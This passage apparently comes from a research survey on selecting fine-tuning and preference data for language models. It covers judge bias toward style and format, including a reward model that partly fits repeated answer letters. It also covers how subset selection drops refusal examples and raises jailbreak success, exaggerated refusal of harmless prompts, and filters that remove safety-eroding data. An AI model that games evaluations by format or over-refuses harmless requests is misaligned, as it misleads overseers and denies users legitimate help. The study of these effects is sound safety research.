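The second Skywork series led on all seven benchmarks, including the new ones. Although this seems to answer the worry about overfitting, Zhilin Wang was not convinced. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) looked at the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks. Each prompt ends by asking the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". The instruction only makes answers easier for a program to extract, so removing both it and the repeated letters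 in the responses shouldn't make the correct response harder to recognise.

| Reward model | Original | Letters removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 8B, with flipped pairs added | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2 8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen3 8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork 8B, original | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork 8B, cleaned | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The first model lost 21 questions and the others lost seven to nine. Its extra training data was the label-swapped pairs, whose benefit had suggested that many of the original labels were wrong. On these questions, though, the extra data raised the score by 5.8 points with the repeated letters and lowered it by 3.2 without them, so some of the gain came from fitting a format. The test covers only part of one benchmark, and Wang says its design isn't perfect. It doesn't show that the gains on the other six benchmarks have the same cause.

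A search for copied text isn't enough to rule out resemblance to the test. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared 13 words in a row with a test prompt, then checked the responses for shorter matches and found no real overlap. A paraphrased question, or a new question in the same unusual format, would pass that check. But they also report that the second series' best 8B model trained without the flipped pairs agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal set of comparisons, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. This suggests that better agreement with people accounts for some of the improvement.

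### What judges reward

A subset can suit a judge model without resembling the test's questions. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate models' responses to the 500 difficult requests in Arena-Hard-Auto for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges.

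| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that judges ignore correctness. The same judge gave all the ratings at once, so a good impression of the style could have raised its correctness rating, or the reverse. Stronger models may also both write better and make fewer mistakes.

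In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the best-scoring fine-tuned model and introduced one kind of fault at a time into all of them. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The faults aren't equally large, since a false fact may affect one sentence and sarcasm affects every sentence. But a developer who used this judge to compare datasets would learn much more about tone and length than about errors.

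#### Nineteen benchmarks with fixed answers

Feuer and colleagues then combined 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, which together have over 152,000 items with known answers. They used these to compare versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on public datasets. The size of the SFT dataset and the diversity of its prompts predicted the results better than the curation method did. Arena-Hard scores, however, did not follow dataset size in the same way.

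This goes against LIMA's claim that a small curated set is enough, but the comparison was between datasets from different sources, not subsets of one dataset, and the larger ones may have been better in other ways. Even if a dataset of 200,000 examples does worse than a separate one of three million, the best tenth of the larger set could still beat the whole of it. The comparison does show that small datasets can look better on a judged benchmark than on 19 other tests.

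A matching topic didn't guarantee a good result either. A model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples from MetaMath scored 3.3 on the mathematics tests, while Llama 3 Instruct, which had much larger and broader training, scored 13.8. A model trained on another mathematics set, Numina-CoT, scored 13.0.

Preference training widened the gap between the two kinds of test. Adding DPO to a model trained on Magpie data raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8. Its safety score rose by 5.0 points and instruction following by 1.9, while world knowledge fell by 1.8. Most studies of preference subsets use judges like Arena-Hard's, so a gain of several points in win rate may come with very little change in anything else.

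#### Wrong answers that win

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) give the clearest example of a judge preferring style in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples made for the task. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA | Judge prefers task data |
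|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA model was wrong about 85% of the time and still won 84.4% of the comparisons. However the two models' errors overlapped, the task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions. The LIMA model failed to win on only 15.6%, so the judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2%.

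The task data trains the model to write terse sub-questions and short answers, whereas LIMA's examples read like a helpful chatbot, which probably explains the judge's preference on GSM8K. On SubQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, the same judge preferred the more accurate model by almost three to one. Judges can evidently recognise better answers in some settings, and the size of the style effect depends on the task.

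Raghavendra and colleagues also counted each kind of mistake their models made as they trained on more data. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. A small subset can therefore teach style almost as well as the full dataset, and a test that mostly measures style will show little benefit from the additional data. This fits the results of Cui and colleagues, whose subset clearly beat the full dataset on judged tests and roughly tied with it on tests scored by a program.

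### Keeping the longest responses

Selecting by length is a good test of how much a subset's success depends on the judge's preferences, because length is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest responses, but this could be almost entirely because GPT-4 prefers long answers.

Zhao and colleagues argue that a judge's preference for length doesn't fully explain their results. They got similar results with a second judge, PaLM 2, although both judges could share that preference. More convincingly, their models remained competitive on benchmarks of factual knowledge, where longer answers don't score higher.

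Choosing long responses also did well on fixed-answer benchmarks in Shen's experiment and, for Llama 3, when researchers chose by length within clusters.

A thousand long responses also give the model many more tokens to learn from than a thousand random ones, so a control with the same number of examples doesn't match the amount of training data. Researchers could match the subsets by total tokens and score the models on tests with fixed answers. If the long responses still did better, neither the extra text nor the judge's preference could be the reason.

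### Shared habits in LIMA

People can match a test to the training data without using a program. The LIMA paper acknowledges that the authors who wrote training examples and those who wrote test prompts had significant contact beforehand, which gave them "shared priors" visible in the data. They may have had similar ideas of what a person would ask a chatbot and what a good request looks like.

This gives LIMA an advantage over models whose developers had never met the people writing the test. The test still has some value, because some of its prompts came from outside the research team and the crowd workers who compared the answers had no stake in the outcome. The LIMA paper also rated responses to 20 test prompts whose format did not resemble any training example. It rated 45% of LIMA's responses excellent, compared with 50% in a general sample of 50 prompts. With only 20 prompts, that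 difference could be due to chance, and a real disadvantage of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

### When people and fixed answers agree with the judge

Human raters have confirmed some of the judged gains, as in the AlpaGasus study, so those gains are probably not just a quirk of one judge model. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are more accurate, because people and judge models may favor the same things. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models and found that Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better response, but only 0.40 with HELM, a large set of tests with fixed answers.

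Fixed-answer tests, which don't use a judge, also sometimes favour the subset, as with UltraMix and, by small margins on most tests, AlpaGasus. Style can't easily explain these results, unless a habit such as ending with a clearly marked answer helps the scoring program. A shift in topics can still explain them. For example, the pairs that the researchers added back to UltraMix mainly covered skills that its benchmarks test.

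## Losing rare safety examples

Most benchmarks used to compare subsets with full pools, including those used for UltraMix, don't measure compliance with harmful requests. A selector could therefore drop nearly all of a pool's safety examples without lowering any reported score.

### Why a selector might drop refusals

Refusals in published safety data can be short and alike. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses to 2,000 harmful questions. In one published sample, the response to a request for a burglary guide starts "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I cannot" and is under 300 characters long. Another, which declines to list insults, starts "As an AI language model".

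Many selection rules would probably rank such responses low:

- A rule that keeps the longest responses leaves them out.
- LIMA's rule for Stack Exchange answers would reject them twice, for their length and for using the first person. Zhou and colleagues wrote their refusals by hand and didn't apply the rule to them.
- A model should learn a much-repeated refusal quickly, so a rule that keeps slow-to-learn examples would tend to discard it.
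- A rule against near-duplicates might treat a hundred refusals as one, if it mostly compares responses.
- LESS and RDS+ would have little reason to pick refusals if none of their target items is a harmful request.

It is harder to predict how a helpfulness score would treat refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' safety responses, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. A judge model whose scores matched those reactions would mark refusals down. But a reward model can learn to score refusals higher if its training pairs label refusing a harmful request as the better response.

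Developers sometimes trim safety data on purpose. For their first reward models, Liu and colleagues tried adding pairs from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, to the Skywork preference data. On their internal validation set, the reward model's general preference ability fell by more than its safety improved, so they filtered the safety pairs until the loss in general ability was negligible. The remaining pairs still improved safety, but a developer without a safety score would have had no reason to keep any of them.

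No one seems to have published a count of safety examples before and after quality selection. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* comes fairly close, since it examines which sources each selector draws from, but it doesn't count safety examples or explicitly analyze safety. The closest equivalent is the count of coding examples in AlpaGasus, where the filter removed coding examples at a slightly higher rate than other examples.

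A selector could also raise the share of refusals, so the direction of the change is unknown unless someone counts them. In the pool of 5.8 million examples, IFD drew heavily on ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT, and Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT pick up some of ChatGPT's guardrails.

### What survives a 5% cut

Simple arithmetic shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a pool of 60,000 examples has 300 safety examples, 20 for each of 15 types of hazard, such as fraud or self-harm. A developer keeps 5% of the pool. If each example of a type survives with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n examples of that type disappear is

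(1 − q)ⁿ

With random selection, q is 0.05. If a selector keeps safety examples at a third of that rate, q is about 0.017.

| | Random 5% | Safety examples kept at a third of that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples left, on average | 15 | 5 |
| Chance that a given hazard type disappears | 36% | 71% |
| Hazard types lost out of 15, on average | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Examples a type needs for a 95% chance that at least one survives | 59 | 179 |

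Most of this loss comes from the subset's smaller size. The random cut removes 285 of the 300 safety examples, and the selector's bias removes only ten more. A selected subset and its random control might therefore produce models with similar attack success rates, both higher than the full-data model's. Comparing only these two subsets would miss most of the damage.

The calculation depends heavily on the pool. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes extracting more than 100,000 safety examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, over a tenth of its 939,000 examples. A random 5% of that mixture would still contain at least 5,000 safety examples.

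### Deleting refusals from the Tülu data

The most direct test of losing safety examples comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduces a safety dataset called WildJailbreak. Before adding WildJailbreak to the Tülu 2 instruction mixture, the researchers used keywords to find and delete every refusal already in the mixture. Some of those responses began with a refusal and then complied, which would teach a model to do the same.

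The filter left about 300,000 of the 326,000 examples in the full Tülu 2 mixture, so it probably removed less than a tenth. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for two epochs on the full mixture, on the filtered mixture, and on the filtered mixture with several kinds of safety data added. The first two columns of scores below are the AlpacaEval win rate and the ASR on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests. The last two come from WildJailbreak's own test prompts, which are harmful or harmless requests disguised in similar ways, for instance as fiction or research.

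| Training data | AlpacaEval | ASR, direct requests | ASR, disguised requests | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mixture | 72.7 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 1.6 |
| Refusals deleted | 75.9 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Deleted, older public safety data added | 70.4 | 66.0 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| Deleted, WildJailbreak added | 74.6 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Deleted, only its direct prompts added | 72.4 | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
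| Deleted, only its disguised prompts added | 72.6 | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Deleted, only its harmful prompts added | 73.9 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

Deleting the refusals raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 3.2 points and nearly tripled the attack success rate on direct requests. On another test, the share of responses that were toxic toward particular groups rose from 3.3% to 65.9%. The MT-Bench score fell only from 5.87 to 5.84. A researcher who looked only at AlpacaEval would have reported another case of a subset beating the full dataset.

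The win rate may have risen because the deletion made the model less likely to decline ordinary requests, or because the contradictory refusals were bad examples of writing. It could also have risen by chance, since each version has a single reported score. The rise in harmful compliance is far too large for chance to be a likely explanation. A random deletion of the same size would have been a useful control, but removing less than a tenth of the mixture at random would be very unlikely to triple the ASR.

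In the third row, adding older public safety data made the model comply with more direct requests than it did when trained on no refusals at all. *WildTeaming at Scale* suggests that this data came from preference pairs, in which the preferred response only has to be better than the other one and may still be poor. Losing safety examples is therefore harmful only when they show the behaviour the developer wants.

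#### Removing the safety data from Tülu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a newer mixture and carefully chosen safety datasets. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the whole mixture and again without the safety datasets. The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. AlpacaEval 2 stayed at 12.4, MMLU went from 62.1 to 62.0, and GSM8K rose from 76.2 to 76.9.

Without the safety data, the overall average fell from 60.1 to 58.0, but safety is one of the 12 scores in that average. The average of the other 11 fell only from 57.1 to 56.5, even though more than 100,000 examples had been removed. The full mixture's overall average varied by 0.3 points across five random seeds, so a 0.6-point drop on the other tests would be easy to dismiss. The developers call the safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it affects the safety score and little else. This makes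 safety data easier to add, but it also means that general benchmarks hardly show when the data is missing.

Both experiments began with base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The results could be different when fine-tuning a chat model that has already learned to refuse. In that case, a selector might even help by removing examples that weaken the existing refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) aims to find such examples.

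### How many safety examples are enough

To see what LIMA had learned from its 13 safety examples, Zhou and colleagues checked its answers to 30 potentially sensitive test prompts. It answered 24 safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. Failures were more common when the malicious intent was only implied.

This suggests that 13 examples can teach something, but the experiment didn't test a version of LIMA without them. The 65B base model may have learned some caution in pretraining, and the 20 sensitive prompts without malicious intent may have been easy to answer safely. The 13 examples also made up 1.3% of LIMA's data, while the 15 that survive the random cut above make up only 0.5% of a 3,000-example subset.

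Bianchi and colleagues took 20,000 random Alpaca examples, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and two other models for up to four epochs. Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores started to fall with 100 safety examples and were substantially lower with 500 to 1,000.

Two different classifiers and a manual comparison that hid which model wrote each response all showed the same pattern. The AlpacaEval win rate was 30.17% without safety data and between 30.83% and 34.17% with it, with all differences within the margin of error. As with Tülu 3, you could not have told from the helpfulness score whether the safety examples were included.

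The smallest dose, 100 safety examples in 20,000, is a 0.5% share, the same as 300 in 60,000. A random subset with 15 safety examples in 3,000 also has that share, so it should do roughly as well as the smallest dose if the share matters, but 15 may be far too few if the number matters. Neither LIMA nor *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* shows which one matters. Researchers could test this by varying the amount of general data, first with the number of safety examples fixed and then with their share fixed.

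#### Reasoning models and disguised requests

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7B reasoning model on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples plus 100 harmless requests, without a general data pool. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on 50 harmful questions, asked directly and disguised in two ways. Training on 1,000 safety examples gave a much lower ASR than training on 100, with slightly more refusals of harmless requests and no visible loss in mathematics or programming.

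The content of the examples mattered at least as much as the number. All of these results come from the same model and 1,000 safety examples:

| Responses in the safety examples | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 |
| One fixed refusal, no reasoning | 63.3 |
| Safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0 |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for a clear and early refusal | 6.7 |

Training on a thousand copies of one refusal did not change the average attack success rate (ASR). This gives some support for treating near-identical refusals as redundant when selecting data, but those examples also had empty reasoning sections, which might be the real cause. The result also depends on the model. With Qwen3 14B, the fixed refusal cut the ASR from 60.0 to 1.3, but it also cut the programming score from 63.9 to 25.9.

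Many of DeepSeek-R1's own responses that passed a safety filter still had a flaw that Zhang and colleagues call "weak vacillation". The reasoning in these responses includes a refusal of the harmful request but is indecisive about harmless-looking parts of the prompt, such as a role for the model to play. Filtering raised the share of responses with this flaw from 33% to 66% because it mostly removed responses without it. A filter can therefore leave plenty of safety examples but make them worse, as a set, for training.

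A small subset can also preserve safety if its examples are chosen for that purpose. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected 700 of 40,000 examples for their value in safety training. Those 700 gave about the same protection as the full set, which had reduced the attack success rate to between 1.0% and 2.5%. A quality selector doesn't score examples for their safety value, so it may leave these out.

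Disguised requests seem to need more data than direct ones. Another experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale* added 2,000 to 60,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones. Adding just 2,000 improved safety significantly, but the model needed many more, up to the full 60,000, to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones more than 95% of the time, whether the requests were direct or disguised. Bianchi and colleagues succeeded with 500 to 1,000 examples, but they tested only direct requests.

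### Whether one hazard's examples protect against another

If a subset loses every example about fraud, the model may still refuse to help with fraud because it has learned from examples about violence. The chance of losing a type of example would then overstate the harm to the model's safety.

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, tested this kind of transfer between two broad categories of harm. "Global" harms are recognisable anywhere, such as a request about suicide methods. "Local" harms depend on a culture or its history, such as an attack on a minority little known abroad. They trained an 8B model in six languages on data that was 15% safety examples, drawn from only one category or from both. The table shows the share of harmful responses after SFT and then DPO, as judged by GPT-4.

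| Safety examples in training | Harmful responses, local prompts | Harmful responses, global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global harms alone reduced local harms by 59.3% from the starting model's level. Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. So a model can become safer on a category of harm that its safety data doesn't cover.

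Some of these reductions may come from the general data, which made up the other 85% of the mix. GPT-4, the judge, was also lenient, rating 14.4% of one trained model's responses harmful when human annotators rated 30.5% harmful. The model was trained on thousands of safety examples, so the result is weak evidence about a subset with five.

Transfer was weaker between direct and disguised requests. In the table of Tülu 2 results above, adding only direct prompts reduced the ASR on direct requests from 59.1 to 1.9, but on disguised requests only from 71.0 to 57.5. Adding only disguised prompts transferred better but still left an ASR of 20.8 on direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that even grammar made a difference. Models trained on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models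 trained on instructions did.

*DataRx* (2026) cites earlier research that found refusals of harmful instructions were the most useful safety examples, and that sampling them across harm topics improved results further. So losing a whole type probably matters, but less than it would if each type needed its own examples.

### Cleaning, pretraining and image data

Developers also delete refusals during ordinary cleaning. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) used a language model to generate an instruction dataset, then used string matching to remove responses with phrases such as "As an AI ...". This rule deleted 1% to 2% of the samples, which the paper describes as illegal or unhelpful text. In a 60,000-example pool, 1% is 600 examples, twice the number of safety examples in the calculation above.

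This is the same kind of data and training as in the rest of the subset literature, and the keyword deletion in *WildTeaming at Scale* shows how such a rule can affect a model's safety. The phrase also appears in harmless disclaimers, so some of the deleted responses would not have been safety examples. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model for businesses, describes a gentler option. Its developers reworded training responses so that the model would refuse without apologising, because repeated apologies are a common artifact of safety datasets.

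In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered data much earlier, scoring web text for harmful content and pretraining a 1.7B model on only the safest category. They then gave this model and one pretrained on unfiltered text the same instruction tuning, which included safety data, followed by harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K. The filtered model's final ASR was 43.8%, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered one.

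Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Their later results fit this explanation. When they added versions of the unsafe text rewritten to put it in context, the ASR fell to 33.6%. Adding refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts about why the content was harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

This setup is quite different from selecting fine-tuning data, because the filter removed harmful web pages rather than refusals and the model was small. The five-point difference could also partly reflect the loss of other useful text. A similar mistake is still possible in fine-tuning, where a toxicity filter that scores the prompt and response together could discard a refusal because the request it answers is harmful.

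The third case, from image classification, is even less closely related. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared methods that prune training images by scores such as difficulty. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which a model's confidence in the right label varies most during training. When it cut CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to 10% of its size, it removed some classes completely. Models trained on the remaining images still had some of the best average accuracy, but their accuracy on the worst class was very poor. The method tended to prune most heavily in classes that were already difficult, which suggests that it traded accuracy on those classes for accuracy on easier ones.

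The classes in CIFAR-100 are clearly labelled and equal in size, and its test set covers all of them. A chat dataset has none of these properties, so a lost behaviour is easier to miss in a chat model. Losing one of 100 classes can lower a classifier's average accuracy by up to one percentage point, but a chat model that stops refusing harmful requests can score just as well as before on a test that doesn't include any.

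### When there are too many refusals

Keeping every safety example isn't always best either. When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model on data that included 2,000 safety examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They suspect the data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Later experiments support this. When Zhang and colleagues left out their 100 harmless requests, the ASR fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but the model refused up to 54.7% of the harmless test prompts. With the 100 included, the ASR was 4.0% to 7.3%, and the refusal rate was at most 12%. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the model trained on only the harmful half of WildJailbreak had the lowest ASR on disguised requests but refused 54.4% of the harmless ones. Adding the harmless half lowered that refusal rate to 1.6% and raised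 the ASR only from 0.2% to 1.7%.

Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can be as rare in a pool as refusals, and a selector could lose them as easily. A selector that favors long, compliant responses would keep these harmless examples and drop the refusals, which would make the model comply more often and might raise its score with a helpfulness judge. Keeping the refusals but dropping the harmless examples would push the model toward refusing harmless requests. The training data for Tülu 3 and Command A therefore included both kinds of example, and the *Tulu 3* paper reports that such contrasting prompts helped prevent refusals of safe requests.

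## How selection can make a model safer

Fine-tuning can make a chat model less safe even when the data is harmless. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 11% of the prompts in DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. Compliance rose to 61.75% after fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples and to 80.5% after fine-tuning on 10,000 Dolly examples. Leaving out some of the data could therefore produce a safer model than training on all of it.

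### Base models and chat models

The Tülu models that became less safe without their safety data started as base models, which may get most of their refusal behaviour from the fine-tuning set. For a chat model, the main risk is that new data weakens its existing refusal behaviour.

In *SEAL*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small base model, Pythia 2.8B, in two stages. Preference training on 112,000 HH pairs made it much safer. SFT on a mixed instruction pool that included some unsafe examples then improved its answers to ordinary instructions but made it less safe again.

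Safety can also fall when the later data is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B safety training, then fine-tuned them on mathematics, sentiment labelling or code, and the ASR rose. They treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. On this account, the refusals fade because nothing in the new data maintains them. Their most effective remedy stored some harmful prompts and trained the model to keep reproducing its original outputs on them.

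### Three reasons for a safer result

A subset could produce a safer chat model than the full pool because:

- the selector removed the examples that weaken refusals most
- the smaller set gave the model fewer updates
- the selector kept the safety examples and dropped other data, so they made up a larger share

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide evidence that continued training can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on unsafe responses and subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's to get a "danger direction". They then tracked how far ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights in that direction. When Qwen3 8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the weights moved steadily in that direction, and a safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to below 1. The data stayed the same, so continued training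 on it caused the fall. Most of the fall came late, so a shorter run might have avoided most of it.

Dataset size had a similar effect. After ten epochs, the safety score was 3.8 for the model trained on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 for the one trained on 50,000, which received about 17 times as many updates. Even a random subset could therefore appear to make fine-tuning safer.

### A small share of the data does much of the damage

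Examples also differ greatly in their effect on safety. *Follow the Gradient* cites earlier work by He, Xia and Henderson, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples chosen for their influence raised the ASR to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by estimated risk, then fine-tuned chat models on 1,000 examples from each end of the ranking and on random sets of 1,000. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4.

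| Model and pool | Before fine-tuning | Lowest-risk 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest-risk 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75 | 1.50 | 36.75 | 63.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75 | 2.00 | 37.00 | 91.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00 | 0.75 | 26.25 | 47.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00 | 3.25 | 21.50 | 84.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50 | 0.00 | 26.25 | 45.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.50 | 10.20 | 26.75 | 83.50 |

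All the fine-tuned models had the same number of updates, so the choice of examples must explain the differences. But the high-risk examples had much longer responses, which gave the models more text to learn from. A model trained on very short answers may also say too little for a safety classifier to flag its response as harmful. And the "harmless" data was not entirely harmless, since one of the published high-risk examples explains how to fake a fever to skip school.

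### Learning weights from safe data

SEAL, the method of Shen and colleagues, gives every pool example a weight by solving one optimization problem inside another:

minimise over w: (1/M) Σ ℓ(θ*(w); s_j)

where θ*(w) minimises over θ: (1/N) Σ w_i ℓ(θ; z_i)

Here s_j is one of M safe examples, z_i is one of N pool examples with weight w_i, and ℓ is the average loss per token. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted pool. The outer problem is to find weights that make this model fit the safe examples well.

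Solving the inner problem again after every change to the example weights would be far too slow, so SEAL alternates small updates to the model and to those weights. The full version compares two models, one trained on the pool and the safe data and one trained on the pool alone. An example loses weight if the first model fits it worse than the second does. To save computation, the experiments used only the first model, so an example lost more weight the higher its loss under that model. This loss is close to a difficulty score, so using it could also lower the weight of hard but harmless examples.

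The main safe set contained 112,000 examples from SlimOrca, an ordinary instruction dataset. The pool combined 90,000 other SlimOrca examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones, and SEAL kept 80% of the pool. A selector could therefore do well just by choosing examples in SlimOrca's style.

Shen and colleagues report win rates against the full-data model, judged by GPT-4, instead of an attack success rate. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a win rate of 69.3% after training on SEAL's subset and 56.3% after training on a random 80% of the data. For Merlinite 7B, the win rates were 61.5% and 50.0%. Win rates also depend on how well the model words its refusals.

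SEAL's advantage disappeared with smaller subsets. Training Merlinite on a random 20% of the pool raised its average safety win rate by 15.2 points over full-data training, while training on the 20% SEAL selected raised it by 14.2 or 14.5 points, depending on which small model computed the weights. The random subset had the same share of unsafe examples as the pool, but training on it took only a fifth as many updates. In a separate test with a harmless pool, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 52.6% on HEx-PHI after training on the 90% SEAL selected and 53.5% after training on a random 90%. The results are good evidence that SEAL can filter out unsafe data, but weak evidence that it can find ordinary examples that make a model less safe.

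### Filters that compare activations

Two later methods need only about a hundred harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Both use the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, first look for the layer that most affects refusals. They scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and count how many of 110 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts the model refuses. They choose the layer with the largest change and average its activations over the refusals (r_safe) and over the harmful answers (r_unsafe). A training example with activation r then gets the score

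cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

The filter removes the highest-scoring examples. In the main test, it removed 2,000 of 10,000. The control removed 2,000 at random, and its results are averaged over three draws. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4, as judged by GPT-4o, first after random removal and then after filtering.

| Pool | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
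|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder (programming) | 28.00, 22.00 | 14.50, 10.25 | 37.50, 31.50 |
| PubMedQA (medical questions) | 29.25, 28.75 | 11.00, 10.25 | 25.75, 20.50 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 18.75, 18.00 | 14.50, 14.50 | 26.25, 25.50 |

Filtering helped on the programming data but made almost no difference on the mathematics data. On the medical data, it lowered ASR from 26.25 to 20.25 for Qwen2.5 72B, but only from 56.50 to 55.75 for Llama 3 70B. These comparisons don't include a model trained on all 10,000 examples, so they don't show the net gain.

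The ranking can fail on other models. Wang and colleagues used it to draw five sets of 1,000 Dolly examples, from highest to lowest estimated risk. For Qwen3 8B, the ASR fell from 84.18 with the first set to 1.09 with the last. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the middle set gave the highest ASR, and the first and last sets both gave an ASR below 2.

DataShield uses similar data to measure compliance. Zhang and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3's activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but had shifted toward those that go with complying. They therefore define a compliance direction v, the average activation over harmful answers minus the average over refusals. They use the layer where v best separates the two kinds of answer, and score each training example by

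(h(y′) − h(y)) · v

where h(y′) is the average activation over the training response and h(y) is the average over the model's own response to the same prompt. Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so they approximate h(y) by the activation at the prompt's last token.

Removing the highest-scoring 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples lowered the ASR on DirectHarm4 from 61.75 to 32.50 for Llama 3.1, from 61.75 to 26.75 for Qwen2.5, and from 23.75 to 14.25 for Llama 3. (On Dolly, the results for another filter are identical for two different models, which looks like a copying error, so the Alpaca figures are more reliable.)

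This test has no control that removes a random 20% of the data, so some of the improvement could come from the filtered sets giving the models a fifth fewer updates. The other filters in the comparison are a partial substitute for that control. GradSafe, an older gradient-based method, also removed 20% of the data but lowered Llama 3.1's ASR only to 58.25. Fewer updates therefore probably explain little of DataShield's 29-point improvement.

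Cutting the dataset much further could have a larger effect. Llama 3.1 had an ASR of 26.25 after training on a random 1,000 Alpaca examples, lower than after training on DataShield's 8,000. But a smaller set isn't always safer, since Llama 3 had a higher ASR with a random 1,000 than with 10,000.

### Tracing gradients

*Follow the Gradient*, from October 2026, turns the idea behind LESS around and removes the examples whose gradients most resemble those of unsafe responses. Its reference set is 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. The method has four steps:

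1. Compute the gradient of every unsafe response and every pool example with a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, using only its last four blocks of layers.
2. Compress each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, and approximate that by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v.
3. Measure the similarity of two examples as Σ (u·u′)(v·v′), summed over the layers.
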